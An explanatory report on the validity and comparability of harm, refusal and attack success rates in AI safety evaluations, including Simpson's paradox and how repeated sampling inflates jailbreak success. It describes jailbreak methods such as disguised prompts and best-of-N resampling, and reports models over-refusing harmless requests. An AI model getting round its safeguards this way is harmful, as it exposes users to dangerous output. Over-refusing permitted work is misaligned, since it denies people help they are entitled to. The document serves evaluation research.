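# Whether harm and refusal rates from AI evaluations are stable across model versions and test pipelines

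## How a harm rate or refusal rate is produced

An AI safety evaluation tests how a language model handles requests that could lead to harm, and often how it handles innocent requests that look dangerous. An evaluator sends the model a fixed list of requests (the prompt set), labels each answer, and reports the share that got a given label. Most readers see only this share, the headline rate, which might be harmful answers to 3% of requests or refusals of 92%. They then compare it with the rate for an older version of the model, for a competitor, or for the same model in somebody else's test.

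Developers and researchers routinely make such comparisons to check whether a safety measure worked, according to Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues' *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026). The comparisons are also meant for buyers. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, launched a safety index in *Toward a safer future* (2026) to help users and decision-makers choose between models. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) counts procurement specialists among the readers of evaluation reports. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate validity and reproducibility, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes in *Best Practice* (2026).

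Auditors use harm rates to pass or fail models. In October 2026 the London group Tech Against Terrorism put 627 requests that a terrorist might make to 134 models and provisionally passed two, according to The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026). Models gave a usable response in just under 2% of cases when the user claimed to be a terrorist planning an atrocity, and in 16.9% when the user claimed to be a safety researcher. The results are not binding, but the group wants developers to hold back any new model that fails a common test. If developers did so, a model's release could depend on who the tester claimed to be.

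### One request, from prompt to percentage

The pipeline is everything between the model and the reported rate. Suppose the request is for a message that impersonates a bank to persuade customers to reveal their passwords.

Someone first has to put that request in the prompt set, and prompt sets differ a good deal. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SimpleSafetyTests* has 100 blunt requests about severe harms. The same lab's *XSTest* has 450 prompts, which pair harmless requests that sound dangerous with unsafe requests that look similar. Scale AI's *Fortress* has more than 1,000 adversarial prompts written by experts, each with a benign counterpart. A prompt set may include the bank request as it stands or disguised to get past the model's training.

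The evaluator then fixes the conditions under which the model will answer:

- The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request. A company that builds a product on a model usually writes its own.
- Sampling temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each next token (a word or piece of a word). At temperature 0 the software always takes the likeliest token; higher settings give less likely ones more of a chance.
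- The random seed is the number that starts the random generator. The same seed, on the same software and hardware, should give the same draws.
- A scaffold is software around the model that splits a task into steps or calls the model several times, often with tools such as a web browser.
- A snapshot is one dated, fixed version of the model as its provider serves it.

The snapshot matters because the tested version may not be the one released to the public. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that the UK AI Security Institute had access to an early snapshot from Anthropic. Outside testers sent Anthropic summaries of their findings, and Anthropic could compare these with its own results for the snapshots and the final versions.

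The model then generates its answer, but a provider may also run a separate filter that blocks the request or the reply. From outside, a block can look just like a refusal by the model. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own endpoints and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. This setup sensibly imitates what a motivated user could do, but it means that only the closed models' figures can include blocks by a filter.

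A judge, which may be a person, a rule or a model, then labels the answer. Even a perfect judge could miss harmful material or a late refusal if it receives only part of the response. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) lets a model write up to 16,384 tokens but gives the judge at most 1,024 tokens of the visible answer, without the reasoning that preceded it. The over-refusal judge in *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) reads no more than the first 1,000 characters of a response.

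The last step is pooling, usually a plain average. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which M is the number of prompts and f equals 1 when the judge labels answer yᵢ to prompt cᵢ harmful, and 0 otherwise:

rate = (1/M) × Σ f(cᵢ, yᵢ)

The formula does not specify what counts as one case, so the same results can produce more than one correct rate. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by a company that tests AI models for misuse, reports a November 2026 contest in which people tried to get forbidden output from 26 models. They succeeded in 157,308 of 5.7 million attempts, or 2.8%. Of the 4,508 participants, 1,179 succeeded at least once, or 26%.

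Published pipelines differ at nearly every one of these steps. *Reducing the Safety Tax* samples three answers per test case at temperature 0.6 with seed 42. *RAS* (2026) always picks the most likely token and cuts answers off at 512 tokens. Two scores reported for a model under the same benchmark name may also come from different procedures. HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, originally applied 16 attack methods to its requests and used its own classifier to judge the replies. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* presents results from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard that sends the requests directly and grades the replies with a different classifier.

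### Ten answers, several rates

The invented prompt set below illustrates how the definitions differ. It has four harmless requests, three plainly harmful ones, and disguised versions of those three.

| No. | Request | Kind | What the model does | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop a frozen program | Harmless | Explains | Safe answer |
| 2 | Plot a murder mystery | Harmless | Writes it | Safe answer |
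| 3 | Explain how a lock works | Harmless | Declines | Refusal |
| 4 | Summarise the ban on chemical weapons | Harmless | Summarises it | Safe answer |
| 5 | Impersonate a bank | Harmful | Declines | Refusal |
| 6 | Threaten a neighbour by letter | Harmful | Declines | Refusal |
| 7 | Forge a doctor's note | Harmful | Explains how to get a real one | Safe answer |
| 8 | Impersonate a bank, disguised | Harmful, altered | Declines | Refusal |
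| 9 | Threaten a neighbour, disguised | Harmful, altered | Writes the letter | Harmful answer |
| 10 | Forge a doctor's note, disguised | Harmful, altered | Apologises, then writes the note | Harmful answer |

The harm rate is the share of all test prompts for which the model's answer is judged harmful. The refusal rate is the share of all test prompts that the model declines, whether or not it should. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that the model declines. The attack success rate is the harm rate on prompts written or altered to get a harmful answer. Two common variants of these rates count only harmful prompts.

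| Rate | Answers counted | Out of | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rate | 9, 10 | All 10 prompts | 20% |
| Harm rate, harmful prompts only | 9, 10 | 6 harmful prompts | 33% |
| Attack success rate | 9, 10 | 3 altered prompts | 67% |
| Refusal rate | 3, 5, 6, 8 | All 10 prompts | 40% |
| Refusal rate, harmful prompts only | 5, 6, 8 | 6 harmful prompts | 50% |
| Over-refusal rate | 3 | 4 harmless prompts | 25% |

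The same two bad answers give a rate of 20%, 33% or 67%, depending on the denominator. A metric's name does not reliably indicate which denominator was used. Artificial Analysis calculates its refusal rate over harmful requests only, so this model would get 50%, and a higher value counts as better. A high refusal rate over all ten prompts could just as well come from a model that refuses every request.

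Some answers don't fit neatly under any label. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) counts a response as a refusal if it contains at least one phrase from a list. Answer 10 opens with an apology; if the list includes that apology, the refusal rate rises to 50% even though the model wrote the forged note. Under the judge instructions in *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), a refusal must both decline explicitly and withhold the content, so answer 10 still counts as an answer. Answer 7 neither refuses outright nor supplies what the user wanted, but a judge with only two labels must still give it one of them.

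Answers like number 7 have become a training goal. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* (August 2025) describes training GPT-5 to be as helpful as possible within safety limits, whereas earlier training had centred on refusing. Its example is a question about the energy needed to ignite a firework, which could come from a hobbyist or someone building a bomb. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) allows for the middle ground with three labels: refusal, safe compliance and unsafe compliance.

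They then measured over-refusal and harmful compliance separately in 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation between the two (r = −0.032). On OR-Bench, a set of borderline requests, Airavata-7B refused 40.70% of harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 11.70% of toxic ones. Qwen-2.5-7B stayed below 1% on both measures. With only 21 models, the usual 95% confidence interval for this correlation is roughly −0.46 to 0.41, so the study could have missed a moderate link. Even so, Airavata's results alone show that frequent refusals don't guarantee safety.

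### What the number estimates

The 20% is certainly true of the ten answers, but almost everyone who uses such a figure wants to know about more than those ten. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the old one. Those percentages are facts about the patients in the trial. A doctor who prefers the new treatment is using them to estimate survival rates in a wider population. The true quantity that an estimate is supposed to approximate is called its estimand.

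For a harm rate, the estimand might be the probability that a given snapshot, under given settings, produces a harmful answer to a request drawn from a specified population. An answer counts as harmful if it is harmful by the correct standard, which the judge only approximates. If an evaluator doesn't state both the population and the standard, readers can't tell what the rate estimates, and two rates may have different estimands without anyone noticing.

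A single benchmark score can be used to estimate either a model's performance on the benchmark's fixed questions or its performance on the larger population of similar questions. NIST's *New Report*, on statistical models for AI evaluation, separates the two. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the population, because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. NIST writes about accuracy, but the same reasoning applies to harm rates. *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, from the industry consortium MLCommons, acknowledges substantial uncertainty in its safety grades from prompt sampling, judge errors, and varying responses to the same prompt.

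Measurement theory, which psychologists and other social scientists developed for things like test scores, divides these problems into two kinds, those of reliability and those of validity. Reliability is how closely repeated measurements of the same thing agree. Validity is whether a measurement reflects what it is said to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) draws the corresponding distinction between random and systematic errors. More prompts and more runs help average out random errors, but they don't correct systematic ones, such as a judge misreading every polite refusal in the same way.

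A measurement can be perfectly reliable and still not measure what it is meant to. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine an evaluator who defines an unsafe response as one that contains the word "hibiscus". A computer could apply that rule consistently to a million answers. More realistically, suppose a new version of the model in the table handles requests 5 and 6 as it handled request 7, with a harmless alternative. Its refusal rate falls from 40% to 20%, while its harm rate stays at 20%. The fall is real and would show up again in every rerun, but a reader who took the refusal rate as a measure of safety would wrongly conclude that the new version was less safe.

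Doubts about validity are also common outside safety testing. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found widespread gaps in how they connect a score to what it is meant to measure.

### Three meanings of "stable"

Asking whether a rate is stable can mean asking any of three questions. The first is whether the rate repeats when someone resends the same prompts to the same model snapshot and changes nothing else. The second is whether it stays the same when the pipeline changes, such as when a different judge or system prompt is used. The third is whether a difference in rates between two versions of a model reflects a difference between the models themselves.

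Most decisions depend on whether the rate changed between model versions, and answering that requires knowing roughly how much it varies between reruns and between test pipelines. Suppose an old version has a harm rate of 6% and its successor 9%. If reruns of the old version alone range from 5% to 9%, chance is enough to explain the gap. Suppose instead that reruns stay within half a point, but the evaluator changed the judge between the two tests, and the new judge would have given the old version 9% as well. Then the new judge is stricter, and the model's behavior may not have changed at all.

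Keeping the pipeline fixed removes that confusion, so *RAS* uses the same judge instruction and decoding for every version it compares. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from ten members including the UK, the US and the EU, advises evaluators always to score outputs with the same criteria and graders. It allows more variation in how models generate their answers, since a prompt that suits one model may bring out little of what another can do. Its guidance is mostly about capability tests and explicitly excludes refusal testing, so evaluators of harm and refusal rates have to borrow it.

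A fixed pipeline can still mislead. Suppose the 6% and the 9% came from one unchanged judge, and a second, equally defensible judge gives 7% for both versions. The first judge's results show that something about the newer version's answers changed, perhaps their length or tone, but the two judges disagree on whether the answers became more harmful. An evaluator who had used only one judge would have had no reason to ask whether they had.

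A difference between versions that appears in repeated runs and across several pipelines still may not hold outside the test. A developer may have trained the newer version on the benchmark's own prompts, which can lower its harm rate on those prompts without changing its behaviour on new requests. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private to prevent this. For closed models, the provider's filter can also change between two tests while the model stays the same. Users are then treated differently, so the new rate may be correct for the product but wrong as evidence about the model.

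## When two rates estimate the same quantity

Chouldechova and colleagues, all at Microsoft, argue that a higher harm rate often isn't good evidence that a model is less safe, because the two rates being compared may estimate different quantities or estimate the right ones badly. Their position paper, published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, is about attack success rates, but they think the argument also applies to other evaluations of generative AI.

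### What a comparison claims

In Chouldechova and colleagues' clinical-trial analogy, a doctor uses the survival rate of patients in a trial to infer the survival rate of future patients. Calling the new treatment better is also a value judgement, which requires the survival rate to capture what people mean by "better". Similarly, calling one model safer than another requires the measured rate to capture what people mean by "safer".

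Suppose the researchers had compared three-year survival on the old treatment with two-year survival on the new one. Adding patients would make both percentages more precise but wouldn't make the comparison fair. Using three-year survival for both would fix that. It still wouldn't establish that the new treatment is better overall, because the treatment might have worse side effects or cost more than patients can pay.

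Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions, which together are enough for a meaningful comparison:

- Conceptual coherence means that it makes sense to compare the two estimands. One way to check is to imagine knowing both true values exactly, and to ask whether the difference would answer the question.
- Measurement validity means that each reported rate is a sound measurement of its estimand.

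A significance test can't establish either condition, since two rates can differ significantly just because one of them counts something else.

### Writing down the estimand

To check for coherence, an evaluator has to spell out what each rate estimates. Security engineers use threat models to specify what an attacker wants and is able to do. Chouldechova and colleagues propose a probabilistic threat model, M = (s, 𝒟, 𝒞), with three parts:

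- s, the success criterion, equals 1 if an answer to a given request really is harmful and 0 if it isn't.
- 𝒟, the goal distribution, is the population of harmful requests that the evaluation is about.
- 𝒞, the conditions, covers the attacker's resources, information and constraints, such as whether the attacker could practise on the same model.

If L(P) is the model's answer to request P, the simplest estimand is the probability that one answer to one random request from 𝒟 is harmful:

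α = Pr[s(L(P); P) = 1]

In practice, the judge stands in for s and the prompt set for 𝒟, and either may be a poor substitute. For instance, two equally safe models can get different rates if the judge makes different errors on their answers.

The goal distribution matters even within a single report. Suppose a model has a harm rate of 20% on adult content and 5% on crime. The model may be weaker on adult content, or the prompt writers may have made the crime requests easier to recognise as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another. If both prompt sets were random samples of what real users ask, the gap would mean that the model gives harmful answers to a larger share of users' adult-content requests than of their crime requests.

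Using the same procedure doesn't guarantee that two rates are comparable, since a model may have been trained on the test prompts. Comparable rates can also come from different procedures. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of testing a system for toxic speech in Canada, where the evaluator needs one definition of toxic speech for English and French but has to apply it differently in each language.

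A year earlier, Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, made a similar proposal for machine learning in general. They adapted an estimands framework from international guidelines for clinical trials. The evaluator defines the estimand in four parts, and only then chooses how to estimate it and how to express the uncertainty. Applied to a harm rate, the parts would look like this:

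| Part of the estimand | What the evaluator decides |
|---|---|
| Population | Which requests the rate is about |
| Data handling | What to do with blocked, cut-off or disputed answers |
| Metric | What counts as harmful in a single answer |
| Aggregation | How the labels combine into one rate |

Binette and Reiter want the definition of an estimand to include data handling, which most people would treat as a caveat. Their example is their own work on a system that groups patents by inventor. Annotators had to identify the correct groups, but they could start from the system's current guesses and fix the mistakes they noticed. The resulting score favoured the current system. It measured how far the guesses were from a version without the obvious errors. Binette and Reiter think they should have defined the estimand that way from the start. A harm evaluation would have the same problem if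 its human reviewers saw the automated judge's label before choosing their own.

They also give an example of a vaguely defined population, from a benchmark that tests whether models follow formatting instructions. Llama 2 7B succeeded on 88% of easy questions and 36% of hard ones, while Mistral 7B succeeded on 80% and 45%. Llama 2 therefore scores higher overall if more than about 53% of the questions are easy, and Mistral scores higher if fewer are. The overall ranking depends on the mix of easy and hard questions, which nobody chose deliberately.

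### One answer or many

Harm rates can depend heavily on how results are aggregated. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that "attack success rate" usually means the share of goals an attacker achieves, such as creating a phishing website, although the term suggests the share of attacks that succeed. An attacker who is allowed many attempts is more likely to achieve a given goal.

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a certain prompt with probability p, independently on each attempt. The probability of a harmless answer is 1 − p on one attempt and (1 − p)^K on all of K attempts. The probability of at least one harmful answer is therefore:

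1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.01, this is about 10% for 10 attempts, 40% for 50 and 98% for 392.

The figure of 392 comes from Huang and colleagues, who compared their attack, Generation Exploitation, with an established one, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. They reported success rates of 89% and 31%, respectively. For their own method, they generated eight answers under each of 49 sampling settings, or 392 answers per prompt. A scoring model picked the most promising answer, and a judge then decided whether it was harmful. For Greedy Coordinate Gradient, they generated one answer per prompt.

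Chouldechova and colleagues consider this comparison as unfair as comparing two-year with three-year survival. The published figures don't establish whether Generation Exploitation is the weaker attack. The rival method goes through 500 altered versions of each prompt, so a fairer test could have collected answers to 392 of them.

An at-least-once rate also depends on how the risk is spread over the prompts. Suppose model A has a 10% chance of giving a harmful answer each time it is asked any prompt, while model B always gives a harmful answer on 10% of prompts and never does on the rest. With one answer per prompt, both have an expected harm rate of 10%. With ten answers per prompt, A's at-least-once rate is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. B's is still 10%, because asking again never changes its answer from harmless to harmful.

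Researchers can also use the opposite rule and count a prompt only if every attempt succeeds. *The Great Pretender* (2026) does this to measure how reliably an attack works. Adding attempts can lower this rate but cannot raise it.

| Counting rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer per prompt | 10% | 10% |
| At least one harmful answer in ten | 65% | 10% |
| Ten harmful answers in ten | almost 0% | 10% |

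Depending on the measure, the two models are equally safe, A is much worse, or B is worse. All three results are correct, and which one matters depends on the decision. A company that wants to know how many harmful answers its users will get can multiply the one-shot rate by the number of requests, provided that the prompts resemble what users ask. If it is worried about a person who will keep asking, it needs the at-least-once rate. If A had replaced B, a one-shot evaluation would have shown no change, even though a persistent attacker would now succeed on most prompts.

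A and B are also the two extremes. Any model with an average probability of 10% must have an at-least-once rate between 10% and 65% over ten independent samples. Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers*, a blog post by a maker of testing software, claims that an attack with a 1% success rate will have a 98% success rate if it gets 392 tries. That is true if every prompt has a 1% chance on each try, but if the attack always works on 1% of prompts and never on the others, the rate will stay at 1% however many tries it gets.

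Converting in the other direction has the same problem. Promptfoo suggests estimating the per-attempt success rate as 1 − (1 − rate)^(1/K), and notes that this assumes independent, identical attempts. For model A, the formula correctly converts 65% to 10%. For model B, it converts 10% to about 1%, a tenth of the true one-shot rate. A reader who has only the at-least-once rate can't tell which kind of model it came from.

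### How fast the rate grows

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, give the general formula. If p varies from prompt to prompt, the expected at-least-once rate is one minus the average of (1 − p)^K over all prompts. The average of p alone isn't enough to calculate that rate.

They applied this to earlier data from repeated attacks on Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 8B, using 159 HarmBench prompts. On any single prompt, the chance of having no harmful answer yet falls exponentially with the number of attempts. The average over prompts usually fell much more slowly, because a single attack was very unlikely to succeed on some prompts. The exception was Llama 3 8B, where the attackers succeeded on every prompt within their budget and the overall success rate rose much faster than for the other models.

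Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this into a way to predict the rate for many attempts from a smaller number. They assume that p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. For large K, the expected rate is then approximately:

rate(K) ≈ 1 − C × K^(−a)

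The constants C and a depend on the shape of the distribution. A small a means many prompts have a p close to zero, so extra attempts help the attacker less. With a = 0.4, for instance, ten times as many attempts reduce the share of prompts without a harmful answer to about 40% of its earlier value. A model with a 50% at-least-once rate after 100 attempts would then reach about 80% after 1,000.

Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per prompt to predict the rate after 1,000 attempts. Their average error was less than 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simple baseline. An evaluator can't reuse the constants from that prediction for the next version of a model, because they apply only to one combination of attack, model, judge and prompt set.

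They also found a case where the ranking of two attacks changed with the number of attempts. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had the lower success rate on the first attempt but the higher one by the fifteenth. A laboratory that tested with one attempt and another that tested with 15 would have disagreed about which attack was more dangerous, even if neither made an error.

### Repeated sampling on Llama 2

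Llama 2, from 2023, is long outdated as a product, but researchers have studied repeated sampling from it in some detail. Chouldechova and colleagues reran Huang and colleagues' experiment with the same 100 harmful prompts. They collected 49 answers per prompt under each of the 49 sampling settings, then added two higher temperatures. This let them calculate both kinds of rate from the same answers.

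On Llama 2 13B Chat, the one-shot rate stayed at about 0.2 under nearly all the settings and changed noticeably only at the highest temperatures. The at-least-once rate rose as the settings allowed more randomness, because randomness made the model somewhat more like model A. Harmful answers became less likely on many prompts and slightly more likely on many others where their probability had been practically zero. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average, but even a small probability per attempt can give a sizeable chance of at least one harmful answer in 49 attempts.

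Huang and colleagues claimed that some sampling settings make models more vulnerable. On the 13B model, most of the effect came from combining random settings with many attempts. The single-attempt rate of the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat rose more clearly with temperature, so the larger model's result doesn't hold for every model.

The rerun also raises doubts about how researchers judge new attacks. Chu and colleagues had compared 17 attack methods on eight models, allowing roughly 50 attempts per prompt for each attack but only one for the baseline, the original prompts without any attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of the 160 prompts released with that study, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a temperature of 2.0. The at-least-once rate was 0.83. In the original study, the best attack had reached 0.88 on this model, and most of the others had stayed below 0.6. The two teams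 used different judges, so 0.83 and 0.88 are only roughly comparable. Still, researchers should show that an attack beats sending the unaltered prompt 50 times before they claim that it works.

Few products would run at a temperature as high as 2.0. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, used 0.8, the default in Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. They sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times each. The success rate had been 0% under all three of their judging procedures with one answer per request, but with 100 answers it was 100%, 80% or 50%, depending on the procedure.

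The 100% came from a check that searches only for refusal phrases, and some of the answers that passed it were incoherent. One author read the answers and informally estimated the true figure at about 42%. Even that would be a large increase from zero, but it rests on one person's judgement, 50 requests and a single run.

More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake, so an error rate that hardly matters in a one-shot test can make an at-least-once rate useless. Suppose a judge wrongly labels 1% of harmless answers as harmful, independently each time. A model that never gives a harmful answer will then have a measured one-shot harm rate of about 1%, but an at-least-once rate of about 63% over 100 attempts.

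Nguyen and colleagues also reversed the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna-7B by changing the number of attempts. An attack that rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of requests when it could get up to 25 answers, while DeepInception, which uses a fixed template, succeeded on 32% with one answer. When both could get up to five answers, the rewriting attack fell to 16% and DeepInception rose to 66%. The change also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

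When attempts also differ in wording, success can be counted in another way. Suppose one disguise for harmful requests works on half the prompts, and a second works on the other half. The best single disguise has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on every prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers have used "Top-1" for both kinds of figure. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) accepts the best single configuration as one valid threat model, but argues that a defender also needs to know which prompts succeed under at least one variant. In both attack families it tested, the best configuration missed prompts that other variants could exploit, so a developer who fixed only the failures it found would have left the others open.

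### Prompts that break no rule

Even if two evaluators agree on the whole threat model, including the number of attempts, their rates can still be invalid if the prompts don't represent the harmful requests they are supposed to measure. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at Chu and colleagues' 160 prompts for this reason. The set has ten prompts for each of 16 kinds of policy violation, based on the usage policies of companies such as Google, OpenAI and Meta.

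Without any attack, models gave answers that the judge counted as successes on between 31% and 52% of these prompts, and on 80% or more in some categories, such as adult content. Either the models were very unsafe or many of the prompts weren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found many prompts that a model could answer without violating any reasonable reading of the policies, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps and a question about how the subscription model of adult websites works.

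Chouldechova and colleagues published detailed verdicts only on the ten prompts about political activities. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented this as a failure to enforce OpenAI's ban. Chouldechova and colleagues compared each prompt with the policy that was probably in force at the time. They judged that answering one prompt would clearly have broken the policy, answering seven would have been borderline, and answering two would clearly have been acceptable.

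Much of the trouble comes from the words "can you". One prompt asks whether the model can generate policy proposals for a candidate, without naming a policy or a candidate. Llama 3 asked for more details, which breaks no rule. In the sample answers that Chu and colleagues released, Llama 3 refused the only request that was a clear violation.

Ten verdicts from one team can't establish what share of the 160 prompts is defective, and the seven borderline cases depend on how strictly one reads the policy. Still, the ten verdicts are enough to make the 80% figure unusable as a measure of how often models break the rules on political campaigning. They also matter for comparisons over time, because a newer version's "harm rate" on these prompts would rise if it became more willing to answer harmless questions about campaigns.

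The policy can also change. OpenAI has revised its usage policy several times since Chu and colleagues first published their study. An evaluator who always defines harm by the current policy may therefore apply different success criteria to two versions of a model, even if the prompts stay the same.

### Can anyone compare rates over time?

The Microsoft researchers' earlier paper, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), took the stricter position that attack success rates "generally should not be compared across time, settings, or systems". The abstract of *Red Teaming*, another version of the same work, contains the same warning. The NeurIPS paper instead argues that such comparisons often fail to support the conclusions people draw from them, and it sets out when they can.

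The later position is easier to defend. Suppose an evaluator runs one prompt set on two snapshots on the same afternoon, with the same settings, number of attempts and judge. Taken literally, the 2024 warning would discourage even this comparison. Under the later conditions, the estimands are clearly comparable, and the evaluator still has to check the prompts and the judge. Rates from different papers are harder to compare. Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers often define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the code they release, so readers can't tell whether the estimands match.

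Published responses have mostly extended the argument. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting how the success rate changes with the number of attempts, since any single number of attempts is somewhat arbitrary. Promptfoo agrees that many published rates aren't comparable, but defends the use of at-least-once rates because real attackers get several tries. It lists nine questions a paper should answer, including ones about the number of attempts, the judge and the rate without any attack. If a paper doesn't answer them, Promptfoo advises readers to treat its rate as "directional, not comparable".

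Rough comparisons may be useful as warning signs. Chouldechova and colleagues present their two conditions as sufficient, and a comparison can sometimes be correct even when the measurements aren't fully valid. If a judge overstates the harm rates of both versions by the same two percentage points, the difference between them is still correct. A developer whose own test suddenly gives three times the usual harm rate should investigate, even if the exact figures are unreliable.

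If nobody has documented how two rates were counted, even the direction of the difference between them can be wrong. Feng and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues both found attacks whose ranking changed when the number of attempts changed. A rise from 1% to 40% might mean that a model has become dangerous, or that the evaluator went from one attempt per prompt to 50, so the number of attempts is the first thing to check.

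Some decisions don't need a rate. If a tester gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, the developer knows it can happen and can start working on a fix. Chouldechova and colleagues explicitly exempt this use of red teaming, which they call an "existence proof". They object when someone turns such finds into a percentage and compares it with another.

Evaluators can make later comparisons much easier by keeping every answer with its prompt, settings and label. Another researcher could then calculate one-shot and at-least-once rates for both versions, drop the prompts that break no rule, or have a new judge label the old answers. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run their own experiments because the existing records weren't detailed enough for this.

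## How pooling subgroups can hide or reverse a change

A prompt set usually mixes several kinds of request, and the overall harm or refusal rate averages over all of them. If the mix changes between two tests, the rate can change even though the model handles each kind of request as before. The overall harm rate can even rise when the newer version is safer on every kind. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox.

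### The overall rate as a weighted sum

Let w_g be the share of the prompts that belong to subgroup g, and r_g the harm rate in that subgroup. The overall harm rate is:

R = Σ w_g × r_g

Suppose an evaluator tests version 1 of a model on 900 plain harmful prompts and 100 adversarial ones, which disguise the request. For version 2, the evaluator has collected more adversarial prompts and uses 500 of each kind.

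| | Plain prompts | Adversarial prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 18 of 900 (2%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 58 of 1,000 (5.8%) |
| Version 2 | 5 of 500 (1%) | 150 of 500 (30%) | 155 of 1,000 (15.5%) |

Version 2 is safer on both kinds of prompt, but its overall rate is more than two and a half times Version 1's. A much smaller change in the mix of prompts would have hidden the improvement. Version 2's overall rate passes 5.8% once the share of adversarial prompts rises from 10% to about 17%.

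To separate the two effects, the evaluator can work out what version 1 would have scored on the new mix. With half the prompts of each kind, its rate would have been (2% + 40%) / 2 = 21%. The change in the mix therefore accounts for a rise of 15.2 points, from 5.8% to 21%, and the change in behaviour for a fall of 5.5 points, from 21% to 15.5%. Together they make up the observed rise of 9.7 points. In general:

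R₂ − R₁ = Σ (w₂g − w₁g) × r₁g + Σ w₂g × (r₂g − r₁g)

The first sum is the part due to weights and the second is the part due to behaviour. The evaluator could equally have started from the old mix of 90% plain and 10% adversarial prompts. Version 2 would have scored 3.9% on that mix, so the behaviour part would be a fall of 1.9 points and the weights part a rise of 11.6 points. Both splits are correct, and both show that the model improved, but by different amounts.

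Standardisation means recomputing both rates with the same subgroup weights. With equal weights, the rates are 21% and 15.5%; with the old mix, they are 5.8% and 3.9%. Either pair compares the versions fairly. Comparing 5.8% with 15.5% would be unfair because those two rates use different weights.

If both versions have identical weights, the first sum is zero and only Σ w_g × (r₂g − r₁g) is left. When version 2 is at least as safe in every subgroup, no term in that sum is positive, so the total can't be positive and a true reversal is impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives the general theorem. It also rules out a reversal, whatever the weights, when one version's highest subgroup rate is below the other's lowest. The example above doesn't meet that condition, because version 2's 30% on adversarial prompts is far above version 1's 2% on plain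 ones, so unequal weights can produce a reversal.

Full reversals occur outside AI. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, a larger share of known patients died in Italy than in China overall, but within every age group the share was larger in China. No research paper seems to have documented a full reversal between two versions of a deployed AI model. Outsiders would find one hard to spot because they would need the subgroup counts for both versions.

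In simulations cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a randomly generated table had at most about a 3% chance of showing a reversal. That figure is probably a poor guide to AI evaluations, because evaluators don't change their prompt sets at random. They have good reason to add harder prompts as models improve, and that combination can produce a reversal.

### Why the weights differ between tests

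The most obvious way the mix of subgroups can change is through a revision of the prompt set. The mix can also differ between translated or localised benchmarks, even when they have similar names. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), which sorted the questions of 54 benchmarks by subject, found that more than half of the English knowledge test MMLU covers the humanities and social sciences, while its Korean counterpart is 76% science, technology, engineering and mathematics. A model that scores differently on the two may be worse at Korean, or just worse at one group of subjects.

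Subgroup weights can also shift when the prompt set stays the same, because some answers drop out. A request may time out, a filter may block it, or the judge may return a label that the software can't read. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test with prompts about biological research, 1.3% of responses were unusable for such reasons, and counting them as refusals raises the overall refusal rate from 30.2% to 31.5%. The effect is small, but failures may be spread unevenly across subgroups. If a new filter blocks mainly adversarial prompts and the evaluator drops the blocked ones, the remaining set is easier than the one used to test the old version.

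Dropping refusals from the denominator can even reverse the direction of a change in the harm rate. Suppose the old version answers 50 of 100 harmful prompts, 10 of them harmfully, and the new version answers only 20, 6 of them harmfully. The harm rate falls from 10% to 6% of all prompts because the new version refuses more, but it rises from 20% to 30% of answered prompts.

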